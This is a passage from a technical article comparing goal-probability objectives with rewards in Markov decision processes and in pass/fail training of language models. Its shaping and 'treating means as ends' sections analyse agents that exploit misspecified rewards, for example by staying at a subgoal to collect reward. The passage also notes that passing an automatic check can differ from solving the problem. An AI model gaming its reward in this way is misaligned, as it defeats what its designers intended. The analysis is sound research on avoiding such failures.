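| 50 | eGUBS | 0.917 | 38.7 |
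| 100 | probability first | 0.961 | 94.0 |
| 100 | eGUBS | 0.959 | 61.6 |

On the longer river, the agent cuts its cost by about a third by accepting a probability of success 0.2 percentage points lower. The values of $C_{\max}$ were 44 and 123, so the exact policies need far more memory than one that looks only at the current state. But a policy that could change at only five well-chosen levels of accumulated cost did almost as well.

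GUBS doesn't always give the best trade-off between probability of success and average cost. In Freire and Delgado's earlier tests with a strong current, it was less likely to succeed than a penalty or discounting at the same average cost. The gap shrank when they made utility fall more slowly with cost. A gap is expected because the agent was maximising a curved function of cost rather than its average.

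Crispino's thesis later added a second exact algorithm for planning with GUBS, which searches outward from the start state. It can be faster when the state space is very large or when good estimates can guide the search, but the original algorithm is often better otherwise. Crispino and colleagues also developed an approximate method that plans while the agent acts, for cases where there is no time to compute a full policy first.

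### Damage and very large costs

All of these rules count only what the designer has included in the cost. If cheap breaks a window and the cost measures only minutes, none of the choices in the first table changes. The designer can assign a cost to breaking the window, treat a broken window as a bad state that the run must avoid, or use a general penalty such as the one for lost reachability described earlier. Assigning a cost brings back the problem of comparing things with no common unit, such as minutes and windows.

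Even when damage is assigned the correct cost, that cost may have little effect on what the agent does. An agent that maximizes the probability of success before considering cost will break any number of windows to raise that probability from 0.98 to 0.99. A GUBS agent with $K = 60$ and utilities between 0 and 1 will refuse if the damage is bad enough, but it will still accept unlimited damage to raise the probability from 0.98 to 0.997. Because $u$ has a lower limit, the agent also hardly distinguishes between very large costs. With $u(C) = e^{-0.001C}$, it would let a cost of 10,000 double in exchange for less than one extra success in a million runs. If failure instead carries a penalty of $D$, the agent never accepts an extra cost greater than $D$ times the gain in probability.

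Wellman and Doyle raised a related objection to earlier work by Haddawy and Hanks, which limited how much utility could vary among successes and among failures. If the designer has several goals, utility differences due to the other goals can exceed any such limit. The objection also applies to GUBS, which ranks a ruinous success above a harmless failure. The designer can avoid this by choosing a smaller $K$, but must then give up the rule that every success beats every failure. With $K = 0.5$ and $u(C) = e^{-0.001C}$, an agent that can stop at the start with a total cost of zero would rather do so than succeed at a cost above 693.

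## Rewriting a graded reward as a probability of success

A goal set divides histories into successes and failures, with nothing in between. GUBS accounts for cost by adding a separate term to the utility. A designer can also keep the probability of reaching the goal as the objective and build the grades into the process, using a lottery that turns a partly good outcome into a success with some probability.

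### Three outcomes and two values

Suppose a parcel can arrive on time, arrive late or get lost. The owner prefers these outcomes in that order, and considers a late arrival exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of arriving on time and a 40% chance of getting lost. There are three ways to send the parcel.

| Way to send it | On time | Late | Lost | Goal: "on time" | Goal: "arrives" | Late counts as success 60% of the time |
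|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| road | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| ferry | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| plane | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The owner ranks the plane first, then the road, then the ferry, but neither goal set gives this ranking. If only on-time arrivals count as success, a late arrival is worth 0 and the road comes last, below even a 1% chance of arriving on time. If late arrivals count too, they are worth 1 and the road comes first, even against a 99% chance of arriving on time.

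In the last column, a late arrival leads to a success state with probability 0.6 and to a failure state otherwise. The probability of success is then the chance of arriving on time plus 0.6 times the chance of arriving late.

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, 0.6 is the utility of a late arrival on a scale from 0 to 1. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) describe how an analyst finds such a number in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*. The analyst looks for the probability $p$ at which the person has no preference between the outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. The independence axiom then lets the analyst replace every outcome with its equivalent gamble. Abbas and Matheson explain in *Utility–Probability Duality* that any lottery therefore reduces to one between the best and worst outcomes, in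 which the chance of the best outcome equals the original lottery's expected utility.

### From one outcome to a stream of rewards

In an MDP, rewards can arrive at every step, so there is no single outcome to base the lottery on. The random clock that replaces discounting determines the step on which the run ends, and the lottery can be based on the outcome at that step.

1. Rescale the rewards so that they all lie between 0 and 1.
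2. After each action, end the run with probability $1-\gamma$.
3. If the run ends, declare success with probability equal to the current reward, and failure otherwise.

To write this as an MDP, we add two absorbing states, "win" and "lose". Taking action $a$ in state $s$ now leads to

- each ordinary state $s'$ with probability $\gamma P(s' \mid s,a)$,
- "win" with probability $(1-\gamma)R(s,a)$,
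- "lose" with probability $(1-\gamma)(1-R(s,a))$.

These add up to 1, and the goal set contains only "win".

For the proof, take any history of the original MDP. The clock runs independently of it and stops on step $t$, counting from 0, with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. The chance of success on that history is therefore $\sum_t (1-\gamma)\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$. Averaging over the histories that the policy can produce gives

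$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{win}) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] = (1-\gamma)\,J_R(\pi).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ is the same for every policy, so the success probability ranks all policies exactly as the discounted reward does. The proof doesn't use the transition probabilities, and one can run the clock and the lottery in a simulator without knowing them.

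For example, let γ be 0.9 and let the rewards be 1, 0 and 0.5, followed by zeros.

| Step | Reward | Chance that the run ends here | Chance that it ends here in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.081 | 0.0405 |
| any later step | 0 | 0.729 | 0 |

The success probability is 0.1405. The discounted value is $1 + 0 + 0.81 \times 0.5 = 1.405$, and multiplying it by $1-\gamma = 0.1$ gives the same number.

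Every run eventually reaches "win" or "lose", so the value equation has only one solution and the agent can't wait forever. This removes both problems with undiscounted goals.

Gimbert and Zielonka (2010), in *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games*, trace this idea to Lloyd Shapley's work on stochastic games, in which chance may stop the game in any state and a player receives only the reward of the last state. They give every state an absorbing copy that yields the state's reward forever. Replacing each copy with a lottery between "win" and "lose" gives the construction above.

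In *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, Toussaint and Storkey (2006) first draw the length $T$ of the run, with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^T$. The run gives a single reward of 0 or 1 on its last step. They prove that the probability of receiving the 1 is $(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted value, so methods of statistical inference can search for the best policy. Their algorithm repeats the calculation with an improved policy each time, because conditioning on success once would not find the best policy, as the two-route example showed.

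The same translation works when an opponent chooses some of the moves. *A reduction from parity games to simple stochastic games* (2011) describes a known method for turning a two-player game with discounted payoffs into one about reaching a goal, by adding one random state per edge. The first player can secure a payoff of at least 0 exactly when she can reach the goal with probability at least 1/2. The threshold is 1/2 because rescaling rewards from $[-B, B]$ to $[0, 1]$ turns a reward of 0 into $(0+B)/2B = 1/2$. According to *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Program Feasibility* (2024), a program can also solve games with long-run average payoffs by repeatedly checking whether one player can reach a goal with probability at least 1/2.

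### What the lottery throws away

The success probability preserves the expected discounted total reward but not the rest of the total's distribution. If one policy always collects a discounted total of 5 and another collects 0 or 10 with equal probability, both have the same chance of success. *Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDPs* (Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey, 2006) notes that its version loses the correlations between rewards at different steps. This loss doesn't affect an agent that maximises the expected total. A designer who dislikes variable totals has to account for this variability before the translation, for instance by adding the running total to the state.

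Each success or failure also gives little information about which route is better. In the two-route example with γ = 0.99, under the goal reward, the quick route succeeds with probability 0.0090 and the patient route with probability 0.0092. Both probabilities are low because a run succeeds only if the clock stops on the same step that enters the goal. Comparing the routes by counting successes would take about 2.4 million runs of each before the expected difference reached two standard errors. Averaging the discounted rewards instead would take about 1,300 runs of each.

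The designer can raise these probabilities by giving a reward of 1 on every step from arrival onwards. A run then succeeds if the agent has arrived by the time the clock stops, and the probabilities return to 0.9 and 0.917.

### Bounded rewards and runs that stop early

The rescaling in step 1 needs a lowest and a highest possible reward. Toussaint and colleagues use

$$\hat R(s,a) = \frac{R(s,a) - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

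If rewards can grow without limit, no such formula exists, because there is no maximum reward to map to 1. Loose bounds don't change the ranking, but they shrink every difference in success probability.

The clock also works only if γ is below 1. Without discounting, a run of fixed length $T$ can instead use one step drawn uniformly at random, which makes the probability of success equal to the average rescaled reward. *Approximate Inference for Stochastic Planning in Factored Spaces* (Wu and Khardon, 2022) does this with one bit of memory. Each reward produces a bit that is 1 with probability $R/R_{\max}$, which requires that no reward is negative. On step $t$, counting from 1, the new bit replaces the stored one with probability $1/t$. After $T$ steps, each bit is equally likely to be the one stored. For example, if the rewards are 1, 0 and 0.5 and $R_{\max} = 1$, the final bit is 1 with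 probability 0.5, the average reward.

If every run lasts forever, adding a constant $c$ to each reward raises the value of every policy by $c/(1-\gamma)$, so their ranking stays the same. If some runs stop early, those runs get only part of this increase, which can change the ranking unless the designer also adds $c$ to the reward of the terminal state.

Rescaling can go wrong with the step penalty, whose rewards are −1 before the goal and 0 afterwards. Adding 1 to each reward makes every step before the goal worth 0 and every step after it worth 1. But if the program stops at the goal and doesn't record the later steps, every policy has a total of 0, so the agent has no incentive to reach the goal.

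In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment, and some close variants. The probabilities these agents assign to their possible next observations may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, and prove that the agent values death exactly as it would an absorbing state with a reward of 0.

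The implicit reward of 0 after death is the worst possible reward if rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best possible if they run from −1 to 0. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death with the first range and seeks it with the second. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 receives 0.5 at every step while it lives. Staying alive is worth 5 and dying is worth 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward except the 0 after death, staying alive is worth −5 and the agent prefers to die. If the designer also subtracts 1 from the reward at every step after death, dying is worth −10 and the agent again prefers to live.

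A designer who states the goal as a success probability has to say how likely a run that stops early is to count as a success. If the agent receives no reward after a run ends, rewards from 0 to 1 imply that this probability is 0, and rewards from −1 to 0 imply that it is 1.

### Utility as the chance of meeting a target

Economists reached a similar result by making the standard of success random instead of the verdict on each outcome. Let $U(x)$ be a utility that rises with the outcome $x$ and runs from 0 to 1. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, observe that, under mild continuity conditions, $U$ has all the properties of a cumulative distribution function. It can therefore serve as the probability that a random target $V$ is no higher than $x$. If the target is independent of the outcome $X$, then

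$$\mathbb{E}[U(X)] = \sum_x \Pr(X = x)\,\Pr(V \leq x) = \Pr(X \geq V).$$

The expected utility of a choice is the probability that its outcome meets the target. In the parcel example, the target is "arrive" with probability 0.6 and "arrive on time" with probability 0.4. A late parcel meets only the first target, so its chance of success is again 0.6.

Bordley and LiCalzi derive the same result from Leonard Savage's axioms, which cover cases where people must supply their own probabilities for events. They conclude that an observer can't tell from a person's choices alone whether that person maximises expected utility or the chance of meeting an uncertain target.

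The target's distribution also describes a person's attitude to risk. For a cautious person, most of the target's probability lies at the low end. With $U(x) = \sqrt{x/100}$ for amounts from 0 to 100, half of the probability lies below 25, so the first 25 units add as much to the probability of reaching the target as the other 75 do.

The target has to be independent of the outcome. Suppose a firm wants to do at least as well as a rival that earns 2 on heads and 1 on tails. A plan that also earns 2 on heads and 1 on tails always meets this target, while a plan that earns 1 on heads and 2 on tails meets it only half the time. Both plans have the same distribution of earnings, so no utility function of earnings alone can distinguish them. *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2006) treats the chance of beating a benchmark as the general rule and expected utility as the special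 case where the benchmark is independent of the outcome.

The target reading can also fail when outcomes have several parts. Suppose a robot can collect fuel, cargo or both, with utilities of 0.8 for either alone, 1 for both and 0 for neither. If $U$ were the joint distribution function of a fuel target and a cargo target, the probability that meeting the targets requires both fuel and cargo would be $1 - 0.8 - 0.8 + 0 = -0.6$, which is impossible. A different rule for combining the targets works in some such cases, but *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that not every utility over several attributes has a target form. A lottery on the outcome still works, because it depends only on the number $U(x)$.

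### Swapping the utility and the probability

Abbas and Matheson use the resemblance between utilities and distribution functions differently. Let $F$ be the distribution function of a lottery over money. Integration by parts gives

$$\int U\,dF = 1 - \int F\,dU,$$

so the two functions can exchange roles. The usual summary of a lottery is its certain equivalent, the sure amount with the same expected utility. The counterpart is the "aspiration equivalent", the fixed target that the lottery exceeds with probability equal to its expected utility.

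Take a lottery in which every amount from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and let $U(x) = \sqrt{x/100}$ again. The expected utility is 2/3. The certain equivalent is about 44.4, because $\sqrt{0.444} \approx 2/3$. The aspiration equivalent is about 33.3, because the lottery pays more than that with probability 2/3.

This matters for a company that rewards a manager for meeting a fixed target. Suppose the target is 60 and the manager can choose between this lottery and a sure 50. The lottery meets the target 40% of the time and the sure 50 never does, so the manager chooses the lottery. The owner, whose utility is $U$, prefers the sure 50, which has a utility of 0.707.

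Abbas and Matheson propose using the aspiration equivalent as the target and recalculating it when the available lotteries change. The calculation requires the owner's utility function, so the owner still has to value the outcomes, though the target can help them delegate a choice.

### An artificial success

A goal probability can therefore express any bounded discounted reward if the designer is allowed to add lottery states. Conversely, an undiscounted goal reward can express any probability of reaching a goal. The lottery doesn't help with the 95% limit on using quick, because the probability of winning is still linear in the probabilities of histories.

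After the rewriting, "success" no longer means just reaching the goal. Take GUBS for the earlier choice between thorough and cheap, with $K = 30$ and $u(C) = e^{-0.001C}$, and divide the utility by 31. With probability 30/31, the equivalent lottery checks whether the run reached the goal and declares success if it did. With the remaining probability 1/31, it declares success with probability $u(C)$. Thorough now succeeds with probability 0.970 and cheap with probability 0.980, although thorough is more likely to reach the goal.

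This removes one of the main attractions of a goal, which is that a tester can look at a finished run and see whether it succeeded. Success here depends on a random draw unrelated to the agent's behaviour. An excellent run can fail and a poor one can succeed, so the policy can be judged only by its average over many runs.

The designer also needs a basis for assigning 0.6 to a late parcel. Bordley and LiCalzi argue that people find it easier to discuss targets than utilities, and that a group may settle a dispute about what a target requires more easily than a dispute about values. Their case is convincing when a real target exists. A firm that doesn't know a customer's minimum requirement can estimate how likely each level of quality is to meet it, and later check the estimate. The owner of the parcel has no such fact to discover. Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer three interpretations of the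 benchmark, such as a threshold that the person knows only imperfectly, but admit that none seems completely convincing. Abbas and Matheson avoid the problem by treating the numbers as statements of preference and keeping them separate from beliefs about events. This is the safer interpretation for a designer, because data about the environment can't show that 0.6 should have been 0.7.

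## Training an agent on its probability of success

Every calculation for the two-route example so far has used its transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not know. In the usual setting, the agent knows the states and actions and has a simulator that it can reset to the start or advance by one step. It must infer everything else from its runs.

A goal reward gives such an agent very little information. Suppose the goal lies behind ten doors, each with four handles. One handle opens the door and the other three end the run. An agent that picks handles at random reaches the goal about once in a million runs, and every run before its first success has a total reward of 0, whether it ended at the first door or the tenth. An agent that also records transitions remembers which handles failed, so it fails at most 30 times before it reaches the goal.

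### Dangers too rare to observe

Recording transitions doesn't help with events that the agent has never seen. Suppose each patient try also has a small probability $u$ of ending in the trap. Patient then reaches the goal with probability $0.1/(0.1+u)$, which is less than quick's 0.9 if $u$ is above 1/90. At that probability, the agent needs about 270 patient tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the trap once. If a patient try succeeds only once in a thousand times, the ranking reverses when $u$ is above about 0.00011, and the agent needs about 27,000 tries for the same chance of seeing the trap.

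Safety goals are even more sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities. If a room has any fixed chance of becoming unsafe at each step, however small, the probability of staying safe there forever drops from 1 to 0. In an example from Alur and colleagues, an arbitrarily small change makes a different policy the best one, and that policy is certain to fail in the original environment, where another is certain to succeed.

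Discounted rewards don't have this problem. A policy that is best in a sufficiently accurate model of the environment is also nearly best in the environment itself, because events in the distant future hardly count. For the same reason, no discounted reward can replace the probability of reaching a goal in every environment.

### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

The standard guarantee for a learning algorithm is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The designer picks a tolerance ε and an acceptable risk δ. The algorithm must then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, return a policy within ε of the best after a number of samples that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards, but Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that none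 exists for the probability of reaching a goal.

The proof uses two environments that look the same for a long time. Each is like a room with two buttons. Pressing either button usually does nothing, but with probability $p$ it sends the agent out of the room for good. In environment A, the left button leads to the goal and the right to a trap. In environment B, the buttons are swapped. An agent that always presses the correct button reaches the goal with probability 1.

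The agent leaves the room at the same rate whichever button it presses, and any press that leads to the goal in A would lead to the trap in B. The reaching probabilities of a policy in A and B therefore add up to 1, so no policy can be close to the best in both. Until the agent has left the room at least once, it has no evidence about which environment it is in. Whatever it does then, it must have at least a 50% chance of choosing a bad policy in A or in B. After $N$ presses, the probability that it has never left the room is $(1-p)^N$, so the risk of failure in one of the environments is at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$. Keeping this risk below δ requires

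$$N \geq \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For δ = 0.05, this is 22 presses if $p$ is 0.1, 2,302 if $p$ is 0.001 and 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million. The agent doesn't know $p$, and no number chosen in advance is large enough for every $p$.

Yang and colleagues extend the result to every rule in linear temporal logic (LTL) whose outcome may still be undecided after any fixed number of steps. One such rule is "never enter a bad state", for which Alur and colleagues independently proved the same result. Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on the pair of environments, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of learning a near-optimal policy rose steeply as $p$ fell.

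A designer who only wants to check an existing policy meets the same obstacle. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies proofs that a fixed policy reaches the goal with probability 1. Such a proof gives each state a rank of at least 0, and the expected rank must fall by at least a fixed amount at every step outside the goal. For always-patient, leaving aside the trap that it never enters, we can give the start a rank of 10 and the goal a rank of 0. The expected rank then falls from 10 to $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ after one step.

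If the patient route is broken, the rank never falls and no proof exists. A tester who has seen only failed attempts can't tell a broken route from one that works very rarely. Akshay and colleagues conclude that no number of samples fixed in advance is enough to find such a proof, or even to check one that someone else supplies.

### What restores a guarantee

Setting a deadline makes the goal learnable. If only the first $k$ steps count, the best policy in the room with two buttons reaches the goal with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. When $p$ is much smaller than $1/k$, this probability is close to 0, so every policy is nearly as good as the best. When $p$ is larger, the agent soon finds out where the buttons lead. Yang and colleagues prove that every goal with a known deadline has a PAC algorithm, by converting the goal into a reward over a fixed number of steps. But a deadline can change which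 policy is best, as it did in the two-route example.

Alternatively, the designer can keep the unlimited goal and supply a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on the probability of every possible transition. In *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) revise their 2014 PAC method for reaching goals. According to Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, the 2014 method could need a simulation longer than the age of the universe before it updated a single value, even for a process with 12 states and no choices. Their own algorithm often gives reasonably precise results within minutes.

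Ashok and colleagues count how often each transition occurs and subtract a margin of error from its observed share, which leaves some probability unassigned. They calculate a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal by assuming that the unassigned part leads to failure, and an upper bound by assuming that it leads to success. Suppose the agent has tried each route 1,000 times, with 900 successes for quick and 100 for patient, and accepts a 5% risk of error in each estimate. The margin is then 0.043, and the bounds are 0.857 and 0.943 for quick, but 0.40 and 1 for patient. If the observed shares stayed the same, the agent would need about 74,000 tries of each route before patient's lower bound exceeded quick's upper bound.

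For a broken patient route, the upper bound would stay at 1 no matter how many tries failed, because the unassigned probability might still lead to the goal later. Knowing $p_{\min}$ solves this problem. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, the agent has at least a 95% chance of seeing any given one within 299 tries. If all 299 tries leave the agent at the start, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the route is broken.

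If the same 299 tries lead only to the goal or back to the start, the agent can also rule out the trap at the same level of confidence. Without the trap, patient reaches the goal with probability exactly 1 for any $q$ above zero.

If the designer doesn't know $p_{\min}$, *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) proposes guessing it in stages. In stage $k$, the algorithm assumes that $p_{\min}$ is at least $2^{-k}$ and aims for a policy within $2^{-k}$ of the best, with a risk of failure of at most $2^{-k}$. In the two-route example, the smallest transition probability is 0.1, and the routes' reaching probabilities also differ by 0.1. From stage 4 onwards, $2^{-k}$ is smaller than both, so each stage returns patient with probability at least $1-2^{-k}$. These risks of failure have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.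 As with the earlier sequence of discounted problems, the agent eventually settles on the best policy but can't tell when it has done so.

### Helper rewards that preserve the ranking

None of these methods makes the first success more likely. Designers often add a helper reward for progress to give an agent feedback sooner, but this reward can change which policy is best.

Suppose a climber can take a direct path that reaches the summit with probability 0.4, or go to a hut and attempt the summit from there, which succeeds with probability 0.3. A failed attempt ends in a trap. If the climber receives a bonus of 0.5 for reaching the hut, the route through the hut is worth $0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8$, so the climber chooses the worse route.

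Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds a reward of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Over a run of $T$ steps, all the terms in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every policy starts in the same state, so only the final term can affect the ranking. That term is 0 if every state where a run can end has a potential of 0. On runs that never end, it tends to 0 if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Under these conditions, the helper reward adds the same constant to every policy's value.

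If the hut has a potential of 0.5 and every other state has a potential of 0, with γ = 1, the climber gains 0.5 on reaching the hut and loses 0.5 on leaving it.

| Reward | Direct path | Through the hut | Stay at the hut |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal reward only | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| with a bonus of 0.5 for reaching the hut | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| with the potential, and the end of the run at potential 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
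| with the potential, but no charge if time runs out at the hut | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The last row shows an easy mistake. If the program stops a run at a time limit, it must treat the stop as a move to a state with potential 0 and take back the 0.5. Otherwise, the best policy is to wait at the hut. Waiting is also the best policy without a time limit if γ is 1, because a climber who stays forever never loses the 0.5. With γ = 0.99, each step of waiting reduces the reward by 0.005, and the discounted total of these reductions exactly cancels the gain.

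A good potential gives feedback on each decision before the run ends. Suppose the potential of each state is the highest probability of success from that state, and 0 once the run has ended. With γ = 1, the expected reward for a step, including the helper reward, is 0 if the action preserves this probability and negative otherwise. Going to the hut gives an immediate reward of −0.1, because the chance of success drops from 0.4 to 0.3. A designer who knew all these probabilities would hardly need to train the agent, but even a rough guess provides feedback and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

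Designers also use helper rewards to train language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) gives 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format in one of its two tasks, to counter a tendency to leave out the reasoning. The format bonus isn't a difference of potentials, so it changes the objective. A model earns more reward on average by following the format unless doing so lowers its chance of a correct answer by more than about 11 percentage points.

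### Treating means as ends

The climber's bonus does limited harm because the agent receives it only once. The harm can be much greater if the agent can stay at a subgoal and collect the reward at every step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) demonstrates this in an example with three states and average reward as the objective.

The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. If it chooses to move, it has a small chance of reaching the "instrumental goal", where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the "terminal goal", which has a large reward but sends it straight back to the common state.

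Suppose the chance of leaving the common state is 0.01 per step and the large reward is 100. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, so an agent that always moves averages 0.97 per step. If the designer mistakenly assigned the instrumental goal a reward of 5, a twentieth of the terminal goal's, always moving would average 1.03 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal would earn 5. The agent would therefore stay there, and its true average would be −1, the lowest possible. Any reward above 0.99 for the instrumental goal has this effect.

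Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as mixing reward with value, where the value of a state reflects the rewards likely to follow it. They prove that mixing any fixed share of value into the reward leads to the worst outcome if the terminal reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. With the numbers above, a share of about 2% is enough.

Learning rewards from people's choices can produce such a mixture. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike the taste but expect better health. If the learning method assumes that people compare only immediate rewards, it will count the later benefits as part of the immediate reward for eating vegetables. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons between single steps, a common method learns the value function plus a constant instead of the reward.

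The same values would do no harm if they were used as potentials, because the helper rewards on a round trip would cancel and staying at the instrumental goal would earn nothing extra. The theorem covers only this three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures when the agent can easily stay in promising states and can rarely revisit highly rewarding ones.

### Language models and pass/fail checks

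Language models learning to solve mathematics or programming problems are often rewarded almost entirely for reaching a goal. The model writes a response, a program checks it, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The expected reward is therefore the probability that a sampled response passes the check, though passing isn't always the same as solving the problem. Each response ends, so the objective doesn't need a discount. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives automatic checking as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

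The lack of early feedback remains a problem. Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that training on correct answers can't make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce them. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 responses, and writes 16 responses to it per update, still gets no correct answer to that problem in 98% of updates.

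A pass/fail reward also trains the model's answer but not its confidence in that answer, as *SanSi* (2026) explains. The model maximises this reward by choosing the most likely option every time. *SanSi* subtracts from the reward the probability that the model gave to its answer, so that training reduces, on average, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the target distribution. In three training runs, accuracy was between 71.6% and 71.7%, compared with 71.3% to 72.6% for ordinary supervised training, and the model's stated probabilities were closer to its actual success rates each time.

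### Combining success rates across problems

A model trains on many problems, so the designer has to combine their success probabilities into one objective. *SPEED-RL* (2025) states this objective as the average pass rate. Davis and Recht show that several popular algorithms instead maximise the average of $h(p)$, where $p$ is the success probability on a problem and $h$ is an increasing function that depends on the algorithm.

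The weights an algorithm gives its sampled responses determine the function. If these weights multiply the gradient of $p$ by $w(p)$, the algorithm follows the gradient of a function of $p$ whose derivative is $w$.

- REINFORCE, the basic method, gives every correct response a weight of 1, so $h(p) = p$.
- Rejection sampling keeps only the correct responses and averages over them. This divides the gradient by $p$, so $h(p) = \log p$.
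- GRPO (short for "Group Relative Policy Optimization") divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With many samples, $h(p)$ is close to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

Another objective is pass@k, which *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) defines as the probability that at least one of $k$ independent responses is correct. If each response to a problem is correct with probability $p$, this is $1-(1-p)^k$.

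For a single problem, all these objectives have the same best policy. Their best policies can differ when a gain on one problem comes with a loss on another. Suppose model A solves each of two problems half the time, while model B always solves one and solves the other 10% of the time. The table also gives the weight of a small improvement at different success rates. These weights are comparable only within a row.

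| Average over problems of | Weight at $p$ = 0.1 | Weight at $p$ = 0.9 | Model A (0.5, 0.5) | Model B (1.0, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.500 | 0.602 |
| $\log p$ | 10 | 1.11 | −0.693 | −1.151 |
| pass@4 | 2.92 | 0.004 | 0.938 | 0.672 |

Model B has the higher average pass rate, and its lead is even larger under GRPO's objective. Model A scores higher under the logarithm and pass@4 because they give much more weight to the problem that model B rarely solves.

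The logarithm and pass@k are closely related. Davis and Recht calculate the exact objective of rejection sampling with $M$ responses per problem, and their formula can be rewritten as

$$\text{pass@1} + \tfrac12\,\text{pass@2} + \dots + \tfrac1M\,\text{pass@}M.$$

As $M$ grows, this approaches the logarithm plus a constant that depends only on $M$.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other function to the plain average. That is a sensible default if users receive a single response. But if a program can check four attempts and keep a correct one, as with computer-checked proofs, pass@4 is the probability of success. It is also an ordinary expected reward if we treat the four responses as one run.

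### Training for several attempts

An algorithm can estimate pass@k from a larger group of responses. If $N_{\text{neg}}$ out of $N$ responses are wrong, the share of possible groups of $k$ that contain at least one correct response is

$$1 - \binom{N_{\text{neg}}}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

If six of eight responses are wrong, the estimate for pass@4 is $1 - 15/70$, or about 0.79. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) gives the resulting training weights under a 2025 method by Chen and colleagues. For pass@4 with eight responses, each correct response has a weight of 1 if it is the only one, 0.52 if there are two and 0.12 if there are four. With five or more correct responses, every group of four contains a success, so the problem no longer affects training.

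Training on the plain pass rate can lower pass@k, as it would if it turned model A into model B. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* cites experiments by Yue and colleagues in which the original model's pass@k overtook the trained model's as $k$ increased. Other researchers have linked this to less diverse responses from the trained model.

*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds no such reversal for up to 32 attempts. It compares results on five benchmarks for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, before and after training with GGPO, the paper's own method.

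| Pass@k, in % | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 19.2 | 47.4 | 62.7 |
| GRPO | 42.6 | 61.4 | 69.4 |
| GGPO | 46.6 | 66.2 | 73.9 |

GRPO's lead over the original model shrinks from 23 percentage points with one attempt to 7 with 32 attempts, and GGPO's lead shrinks from 27 points to 11. These results come from a single training run per method, and they don't show whether the original model would overtake either method with more than 32 attempts.

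## Choosing between a goal probability and a reward

Language models that learn from pass/fail checks have a goal probability as their objective, largely because the checks were easy to write. A designer who is free to choose the objective has better reasons for using a goal probability, although each reason has its limits.

### What a goal probability offers

Stating a goal requires no units or weights. The designer of a delivery robot can write "the parcel arrives within half an hour and nobody gets hurt" without deciding how many late parcels are as bad as one injury.

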